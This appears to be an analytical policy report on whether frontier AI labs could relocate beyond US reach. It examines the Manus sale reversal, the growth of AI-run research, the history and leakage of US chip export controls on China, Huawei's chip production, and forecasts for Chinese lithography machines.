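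In October, Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). It planned to hire in China and abroad, and had begun building a team for a Chinese version of its product.

Beijing undid a sale between a Singaporean company and an American one about nine months after the seller had left China. It could do this partly because the buyer, Meta, gets about a tenth of its revenue from advertisers in China. A laboratory that moved to a host with no business in the laboratory's home country would be harder for that country to reach.

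The order also came too late to undo everything, because Meta had owned Manus for almost four months and a regulator cannot make engineers forget what they have learned from new colleagues. 华侨网's *Manus重新布局中国市场，创始人发文* (2026) reports that in September Meta released its own agent, Muse, which quickly climbed the app rankings. It is not publicly known whether Muse uses anything from Manus.

Manus is weaker evidence about frontier laboratories than about start-ups in general. It built its agent on other companies' models, so it had no large cluster to move and could rent what it needed from Singapore.

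### When models do the research

All of this assumes that AI research needs many skilled people, which is becoming less true. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that AI worked alongside people on more than 90% of the research, and that about 30,000 agents were active at a time on the company's main internal platform. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the work Anthropic measured.

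The agents seem to make a large difference. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and messier research may have gained less.

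Anthropic expects companies of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to the news site The Decoder. To match even 10,000 people, AI would have to do 99% of the work, and Anthropic is still a long way from that. As AI does more, the work left to people limits the pace, and at Anthropic the new bottleneck is human review of code. A relocated laboratory in a hurry could choose to review less of its code.

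If AI research were automated, relocating it would require model weights and chips instead of scarce researchers. Training a researcher takes years, but anyone with a capable model's weights can start new copies in minutes, limited only by the chips available to run them. Copying the weights would also transfer some of the know-how that used to leave a laboratory only with its staff. Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would become far less effective. He adds that a model able to do AI research could improve methods rapidly just by running, without another large training run.

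Chip controls would matter more in that case, since 30,000 agents need far more hardware than 30 employees do. The controls would also have to cover clusters that only run models, which can be much smaller than those used for frontier training. A laboratory with few employees also has few people who might refuse to take part or report it. The draft treaty relies on such people to expose secret projects and offers them asylum.

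## What have the chip export controls on China shown?

Since 2019 the United States and its allies have denied China a growing list of chips and chipmaking machines. These controls are the closest any policy has come to testing whether chokepoints can keep frontier AI from relocating. The test is imperfect because the governments wanted to slow China down rather than stop it, and because they changed the rules nearly every year and left gaps each time.

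### The sequence of controls

| Date | What changed | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government lets ASML's licence to sell an EUV machine to China lapse | DUV machines and nearly all finished chips |
| October 2022 | The US requires licences for the fastest AI chips and many chipmaking tools | Nvidia's A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | The US adds the A800 and H800 | Nvidia's H20, and chips rented abroad |
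| January 2025 | The US issues a worldwide licensing system, the "diffusion rule" | Much the same, since the government never enforced it |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20 | Huawei's chips and chips rented abroad |
| January 2026 | The US starts to consider sales of the H200 case by case | H200s, in limited numbers |
| November 2026 | The US restricts the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies, and requires licences for five more countries | Small rented clusters, and chips inside the US |

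The buyer in 2019 was the Chinese foundry SMIC. The first Trump administration lobbied against the sale, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. This is the only control in the table with no known leak of finished goods, probably because ASML is the only seller and its engineers have to install and service every machine. AI chips, by contrast, are made by the million, and any competent data centre operator can install them.

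The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security based its October 2022 export limits on both a chip's speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on two products, named them the A800 and H800, and sold them in China for a year. The bureau then dropped the link-speed test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

Since then it has relied mainly on total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,400, or 15% of the H100's. This made it poor for training models, but its memory is faster than the H100's, which made it good for running them.

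China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips by the time the United States restricted their export in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips amount to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that ignores memory and so understates the H20's usefulness for inference. The United States lifted the restriction in July 2025, but the Chinese government then limited H20 imports.

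The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and many accounts date the rule's end to then. The administration formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The removal also ended a control on the weights of certain AI models. American rules on chips have therefore become stricter, while the main rule on finished models has ended.

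American documents from late 2026 often use "super intelligence", or "SI", for what earlier ones call AI. The bureau's press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), concerns the kind of chips data centres already use, not machines more intelligent than people.

### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule lets American officials require a licence for an AI chip even if it travels from a Taiwanese fab to a buyer in Malaysia without entering the United States. The rule has several versions, but each sets two conditions. The product must be the direct result of particular American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is the direct result of such technology or software. It must also be going to a specified destination or recipient.

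Every leading fab meets the first condition, because American companies sell nearly all chip design software and most of several kinds of chipmaking tool. The bureau applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that year. The October 2022 controls included a version of the rule for advanced chips generally. A year later the bureau listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries then needed an American licence to fill these companies' chip orders, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. In December 2024 the bureau extended the rule's approach to some foreign-made chipmaking equipment with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*.

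TSMC, a Taiwanese company, obeys the American export controls partly because breaking them could cut it off from the American tools, spare parts and software it needs, and from its AI customers, most of which are American. A foundry that used no American technology and had no American customers could ignore the controls, which is one reason China wants to build such foundries.

Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026 rule kept the version for advanced chips that applies to shipments anywhere in the world. If a new compute haven appeared, the United States would therefore already claim authority over chips made for it in Taiwan, and would only need to add the haven to the destinations that require a licence.

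### The H200 opening

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than six times the H20's, and better memory than either. In January the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse such a sale. They would now consider each application for a chip with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, are well above the TPP limit.

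The seller has to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips before they are shipped. These conditions would keep China behind the United States but still allow it up to half as many H200s as American customers receive. A government trying to prevent frontier AI in China would be unlikely to allow such a large supply.

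Few chips reached China at first. The Commerce Department approved around ten Chinese buyers, but in July 2026 its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The Chinese government was also deciding case by case which imports to allow. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

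Sales then picked up but stopped again within months. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume. She did not explain why, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

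Beijing also held back purchases of the H200, so sales of that chip are a poor guide to how many chips China would buy if both governments allowed it. Part of China's shortage after mid-2025 was therefore its own government's choice, which makes it harder to judge the effect of the export controls as a whole.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling twice, once from chips leaving the lawful supply chain and once from chips reaching users in China.

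The first estimate starts from American indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were on their way to China in 2024 and 2025. About half of these come from one case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The next largest case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. Press reports suggest that its data centres hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it bought, but nobody has proved in court where the missing chips went.

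Epoch AI reduced the alleged total because some of the claims may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggled chips. Its median estimate was roughly 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second estimate starts from the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume each handles, then added an allowance for buyers who don't go through a seller, which gave a total of about 700,000.

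A weighted blend of the two has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count (closer to 4% of Stanford HAI's smaller total) and about a third of China's AI compute. Most of the smuggled compute arrived in 2025, when smugglers brought in roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents, up from 160,000 the year before.

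The interval is wide mainly because the detection rate is uncertain, and Epoch AI considers values from 10% to 80%. Its central figure relies on what investigators know about tax evasion and corporate fraud, but chip smuggling may be easier or harder to catch than either. Two earlier estimates, from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are broadly similar. This is only mild support, because ChinaTalk's calculation and half of Epoch AI's build on CNAS's.

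Customs records are a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Supermicro case, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all routes.

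Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. One country may record where a product was made while the other records where it is going next. The category "servers" also includes many machines without AI chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues from price that many of the servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia do contain AI chips. Servers on these routes have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs.

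Nanos and colleagues put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and newer chips do more work per watt, so this would be between one and two million H100-equivalents. That is above Epoch AI's median, but it probably includes chips that arrived in 2026. The estimate also relies partly on data that the firm sells to subscribers and that outsiders can't check.

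The legal trade has been smaller than the smuggling trade. If we guess that an H200 sells for about $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales for the quarter came to about 80,000 chips. Smugglers brought in about 120,000 H100-equivalents in an average quarter of 2025. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Chinese companies would not pay that much if they had enough chips from other sources.

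### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei may have gained about as much from a single failure at TSMC. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend chips and found a die made by TSMC, four years after TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. TSMC had been producing matching dies for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denies any business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later put the number of dies at more than two million, citing government officials.

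Each die can do perhaps a third as much as an H100. Two million would equal roughly 650,000 H100s, if Huawei could package them all with enough memory. This is close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips that smugglers brought into China in two years.

Concentrated production can make a leak larger, but also easier to stop. One mistaken customer check at TSMC may have done as much damage as all the smugglers together, and TSMC stopped that leak by refusing one customer. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security told foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless certain conditions show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways around that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer and its parent company are located.

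### Renting instead of importing

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can use one over the internet. Since November 2023 the United States has required a licence to export advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). But Chinese companies could generally rent chips that someone else owned. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had used such gaps "for years".

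The rule of 19 November 2026 tries to close this one. Anyone who sends advanced chips abroad, or passes them on there, now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

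Such a cluster is far too small for frontier training, but a Chinese laboratory could still run a model on it or train a small one. The bureau counts sites that work together as one cluster, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster among linked buildings. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later switches to Chinese customers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. The firm also calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

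The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would go elsewhere. Qualifying buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

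Some remote access remains legal. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take a year or longer between models if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to finish its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026. The new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later, although the model was already late, partly because American companies had made it harder to train on their models' answers.

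If each Moonshot release still brought the same improvement, doubling the time between releases would halve the company's pace, and it would fall another half a year behind each year. This is closer to an upper limit, because a company with more time between releases might make each one better. These accounts are also anonymous, and they describe what companies expected only days after a rule took effect.

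### How far behind Chinese models are

Export controls have not opened a gap of several years. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors under the pressure of late 2026. Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A nine-month gap would be longer than that average but well within the range.

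In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention because it came close to the leading American systems even though the company had comparatively little computing power. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports allegations that Moonshot improperly extracted abilities from American models and used restricted Nvidia hardware to build K3.

The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months does not, because AI is improving faster than it used to. If progress has doubled in speed across the leading American companies, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a nine-month lag now covers about as much progress as an eighteen-month lag did before late 2025. These comparisons also use released models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones that they have not released.

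### Did the controls work?

One reading is that the controls worked, because China has much less compute than it would have had without them. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and the other restricted destinations had been providing 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept a fifth of the market, it would now have about 20% of the world's AI compute instead of about 10%. The comparison is rough, since revenue is not the same as compute and American companies might have outspent Chinese ones anyway. But it is consistent with the high prices of smuggled chips and with what Moonshot expects.

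The other reading is that the controls failed, because they were supposed to keep China from building frontier models and it has built very good ones. Morrison Foerster says the long-term aim is to limit Chinese companies' ability to get the compute they need "to develop and deploy frontier AI models". On this view, a policy that has cost Nvidia billions of dollars and pushed China to develop its own chips has gained the United States a few months.

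Much of the disagreement is about what the controls were meant to do. They clearly reduced China's supply of compute but did not stop Chinese companies from following some months behind the frontier. It's less clear how much of that gap the controls caused, since American companies were ahead before October 2022 and would probably have stayed ahead without any controls.

The good Chinese models are weak evidence that developers can do without the chokepoint, though. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s, which Nvidia designed for China and sold there legally. Others have used H20s, rented chips and perhaps smuggled ones. Almost all of this hardware came from TSMC and the Korean memory makers, as did many of Huawei's own chips. China's success mostly shows how much of the controlled supply it could still reach. Nobody has yet seen what a Chinese laboratory can do without any of that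 supply, though there may be some first evidence in 2027 if the November rule works.

### What this means for relocation

China is the hardest case for keeping frontier AI in place. It has a chip industry, plenty of electricity and money, thousands of trained researchers and a government that does not easily yield to American threats. Even a lag of seven or nine months in such a country may make the controls worthwhile for the United States.

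A government that wanted to restrict frontier AI at home would need much more than that. If American laboratories stopped improving their models today, a Chinese laboratory nine months behind would reach their level in about nine months at its present pace. It might take longer, because that pace depends partly on imitating the leaders and on American hardware. The controls in place up to November 2026 would have delayed a rival in China but not prevented it from filling the gap.

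Russia and Iran, which have far fewer resources than China, are also under American chip restrictions, and neither has produced a frontier model. This is weak evidence that China's resources explain much of its success, since Russia and Iran might not have produced one even with free access to chips.

Smuggling would also be a poor way for a small haven to supply a frontier laboratory. In June 2025, Amazon's New Carlisle site alone had nearly half as much computing capacity as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in two years. China had dozens of sellers and a great many buyers. A haven would need at least as much capacity as New Carlisle had, all in one place. Smuggling could still supply the few chips needed to run a stolen or freely downloadable model.

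Malaysia is one example of how a small country responds to American pressure. It began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it had intercepted servers worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is less than half a percent of the $3.2 billion gap in the trade records, so its own enforcement has achieved little that is publicly visible.

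Banks and suppliers reacted far more strongly. On 13 November, before the new American rule was public, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that banking executives believed about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had halted. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants have tried to sell their chips, according to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite. The companies involved could not risk losing Nvidia's goodwill or misjudging American law.

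Malaysia, however, wanted an ordinary data centre industry and had every reason to cooperate with the United States. A government that had decided to shelter a frontier laboratory would cooperate less, and the November rule does little to stop a laboratory from moving there. Most countries are still not on the American lists. Even in Malaysia or Brazil, an American laboratory that moved its own chips could qualify for the exemption for American-owned companies, because the bureau wrote the rule to keep chips away from China.

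Washington could change this quickly by adding another country before the chips arrived. The November rule added five at once and took effect the day it was published, without the usual prior comment period.

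## How long before another country can make its own advanced chips?

Control of advanced AI chips lasts only until another country can make them on its own machines. That country could then use the chips itself or sell them to a laboratory that had left the United States. China is the only serious candidate outside the present supply chain. Its state-backed toolmaker SMEE has been trying to build lithography machines since 2002, and the government now treats the effort as a national mission.

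### What Huawei makes

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend line, and relies increasingly on the foundry SMIC to make them. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce about 1.5 million Ascends that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia would ship 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so the estimated gap is wider in H100-equivalents: 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. That puts Huawei's output at a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of the range. Companies such as Cambricon and Alibaba also design AI chips, so China's total is somewhat higher.

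Most of these Ascends either contain foreign memory or do without the fast kind.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei is working around its limited supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by putting slower memory in a chip designed for processing prompts and saving its HBM for chips that generate answers. Processing a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while generating an answer requires fetching the model's weights from memory over and over. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

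The shortage also limits what Huawei can build for itself, as the small capacity of its Horinger data centre suggests.

### Memory first, then weaker chips

Huawei would be at a disadvantage to Nvidia if it could use only HBM from Chinese factories. Epoch AI splits that disadvantage into two factors: how many times more usable HBM Nvidia gets, and how many times more computing power Nvidia pairs with each gigabyte.

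2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

In 2026 nearly all of the gap comes from memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only just begun to produce HBM in quantity. It was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and may reach 100,000 in 2028, with fewer defects. The memory gap then narrows, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, so each gigabyte Huawei obtains adds less to its output relative to Nvidia's. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to about 1%.

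Huawei's chips are weak largely because of SMIC's factories. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly that advantage through 2030. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together. Its next system connects 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, though chips at opposite ends of the system share slower links.

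Software is another handicap. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The software problem will probably shrink as more Chinese laboratories have to use Ascends and report what breaks.

The 1% figure is for peak arithmetic. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for some uses, Huawei's share in 2028 would be about 3%. Smuggling more HBM would also raise Huawei's output that year, but only to about 11% of Nvidia's even if smugglers supplied ten times as much as Chinese factories, which is implausible.

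### How much would be enough?

A percentage of Nvidia's output is the right measure for judging who will win a race, but a low percentage is much less reassuring if American laboratories have stopped. The 1% in 2028 is about a million H100-equivalents a year. That is more than half of what OpenAI could use at the end of 2025, so two years of production at that rate would exceed OpenAI's whole supply at that date.

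Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for China, in which the country's HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. In that case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia may produce in 2028, but close to the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide.

Huawei would sell those chips to many customers, and most of the chips would run models rather than train new ones. Even so, if a restriction stopped the American frontier from advancing, Chinese chips could supply a project as large as today's frontier projects within a few years. Developers in a haven outside China would probably wait longer, because Chinese developers are short of chips themselves and would get them first.

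All of this assumes that SMIC and CXMT can keep expanding, and both still print their chips mainly on ASML's machines.

### How an older machine prints a 7-nanometre chip

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses immersion DUV machines, which hold a layer of water under the lens to sharpen the image. At best, these print lines and gaps about 36 nanometres wide, so the pattern repeats about every 72 nanometres. But the finest lines on a 7-nanometre chip repeat every 30 to 40 nanometres.

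Multipatterning gets around this limit in two main ways. Chipmakers can split a pattern between two masks, print and etch half of the lines, then coat the wafer again and print the other half in the gaps. Or they can print one set of lines, deposit a thin film on the sides of each line and remove the lines. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, and repeating the process gives four. Further exposures trim the walls to the right lengths.

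A layer that needs four exposures occupies a machine for four times as long, so the same number of machines produces fewer wafers. The patterns from these exposures also have to line up to within a few nanometres. As a hypothetical example, if thirty extra steps each ruined 1% of the chips, 74% (0.99³⁰) would survive.

Large chips suffer most from defects. If flaws fall at random on the wafer, the share of dies without any is

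yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of flaws per square centimetre and A is the die's area. Huawei's main chip of 2025 used dies of about 6.65 square centimetres, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. For its successor, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei cut the area to about 4. With an assumed 0.2 flaws per square centimetre, that change would raise the yield from 26% to 45%. It would also leave less silicon in each chip to do the computing. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies.

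SMIC could reach roughly a 5-nanometre equivalent with DUV by adding still more passes. CXMT has no EUV machines either, and its advanced memory relies on the same repeated patterning, according to Tom's Hardware. China's shortages of memory and of good logic chips therefore both stem partly from its lack of EUV machines.

### China's own immersion machines

China has now begun to make that machine. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from SMEE and a Huawei-linked start-up, had started mass production (Potkin, 2026). But its planned output was small, at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines in a typical year.

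According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, the Chinese machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class chips in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with several. The *Financial Times* had compared the start-up's earlier version of the machine to a model ASML released in 2008. Many critical parts come from Japan, and delays there have limited production to about five machines. A Japanese export ban could therefore still stop production.

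The first machines are going to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong for testing. Nobody has published how many wafers they can process in an hour or how accurately they align one pattern with the next. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. Twenty unproven machines would add little to that fleet, but they would matter a great deal if ASML's machines became unavailable.

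### An EUV prototype that has made light but no chips

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen, with Huawei in a coordinating role, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not exposed a wafer. Its builders took parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to learn how to copy them. People in the project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees.

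The Chinese government wants the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. One obstacle is the light source. Tom's Hardware reports that a group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines deliver about 600. The Harbin figure is respectable for a laboratory, but China would still need the mirrors and a machine that can run day and night.

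American officials have also suspected that an ASML machine reached China in breach of the controls, which ASML denies. Even if they were right, one machine without ASML's engineers would be more useful for copying than for making chips.

In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source, said 90% of its components were Chinese, and promised a commercial version within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reported that South Korean specialists said the light source performed far below commercial requirements and doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within a decade.

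Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspected that Beijing wanted to persuade the United States that controls were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to researchers' need to justify their state funding. Both motives are plausible and give a reason to discount the announcements, but they are no reason to assume that the work is going badly.

### A forecast from ASML's own history

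In June 2026 Hamish Low, Joshua Turner and Romeo Dean published a forecast for the AI Futures Project in which they try to avoid reacting to each announcement. They define success as large-scale commercial use in chip factories, because a machine that works in a laboratory may be many years from commercial use. Then they ask how long ASML took to make the same progress.

ASML took 12 to 14 years to get from its first EUV prototypes to commercial production. China had a prototype in 2025, so at the same pace it would reach commercial production in 2037–2039. The starting point is less clear for immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips. The industry's effort might date from the first DUV research machine in 1988 or the first immersion machine in 2004, and China's from SMEE's founding in 2002 or its first DUV sales a decade later. These starting points give dates that cluster around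 2035.

This starting estimate is based on the only past case for EUV. ASML had to invent the technology, while China is copying it, which suggests the dates are too late. But ASML sent its 2006 prototypes to research centres that could print with them, and China's prototype has yet to expose a wafer. Treating the prototypes as equivalent may therefore make the dates a year or two too early.

Some of the other forecasts that look much faster are about an earlier milestone than large-scale use. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones. ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel could be right about EUV even if large-scale use doesn't come until the late 2030s. The disagreement about DUV is more substantial. A group of Chinese academics and industry executives has proposed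 a trial 7-nanometre line with only domestic equipment by about 2030. If that happened, the AI Futures Project would expect large-scale use in the early 2030s.

Aishengna's first machines appeared a month after the forecast. They are a sign of progress on DUV, since the press had earlier reported that mass production would start in 2027 at the earliest. But they don't overturn the forecast, which depends on whether SMIC will use them for its most demanding layers.

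### What could make China faster or slower

China knows which approaches failed. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, so engineers in Shenzhen don't need to repeat that experiment. China's funding also doesn't depend on a business case. The third phase of its national chip fund has about $48 billion and explicitly targets lithography. China has also hacked ASML several times and recruits the company's engineers. Liang Mong-song and the engineers who followed him to SMIC had already brought expertise to Chinese chip production in much the same way.

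AI may be the strongest reason to doubt a timetable based on ASML's history. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and AI agents now write most of the code at leading AI companies. AI can also simulate designs and search test data for the cause of a fault. If this help halved ASML's 12 to 14 years, commercial Chinese EUV would arrive in 2031 or 2032. But AI probably won't speed up every part of the work equally, because engineers still have to polish mirrors, wait for wafers to pass through a factory and replace parts that wear out. The AI Futures Project leaves open how much of ASML's time went on such physical work and how much on thinking.

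China's suppliers are also weaker than ASML's were. Zeiss and Trumpf were already world leaders when they joined the EUV project, while many Chinese component makers grew out of university laboratories. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings the country uses, even for older DUV machines, and have barely begun research on coatings for EUV. Progress in optics or lasers would not end China's dependence on foreign suppliers if it still had to import the coatings from Japan.

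Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to use domestic machines, since any factory that can get an ASML machine makes more money with it. SMEE built a prototype 90-nanometre machine in 2011 and has sold almost none since. A Chinese executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate" a domestic machine in its factory.

### Do controls speed up the substitute?

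That reluctance is the best argument that export controls defeat themselves. By cutting factories off from ASML, the United States gives Chinese toolmakers customers they could never win otherwise. ASML makes this argument about the latest American proposal, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report. ASML earns about a fifth of its sales in China, so it would probably argue this whether or not it were true.

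Chinese chip factories bought about 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, around when the export controls of October 2022 began. The Chinese government now requires factories to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, Tom's Hardware reports.

But lithography, where the controls have been tightest for longest, reached only 18%, most of it in less demanding work. Etching and film deposition passed 40%. Chinese companies already made decent machines for those steps, so factories could buy them when foreign suppliers withdrew. Demand alone has not produced a good lithography machine. China's campaign also began before the controls, and Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. China would want its own industry even without the controls, though its factories might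 be slower to help.

The controls probably lead China to develop its own machines sooner, but they also leave it with fewer machines in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban starting in 2027 means China has its own DUV machines in 2033 instead of 2035. China is short of machines for six years and then better off for two. The ban is worthwhile if governments want to keep frontier AI from relocating for five years while they work out how to make it safe, but a poor choice if they need the chokepoint to last into the late 2030s.

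### The MATCH Act

The American proposal is the MATCH Act, which members of both chambers of Congress introduced in April 2026. It would end sales of immersion DUV machines to five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC. It would also stop suppliers from servicing the machines those companies already have. Allies would get 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). If they refused, the United States could apply its own controls to their companies' equipment.

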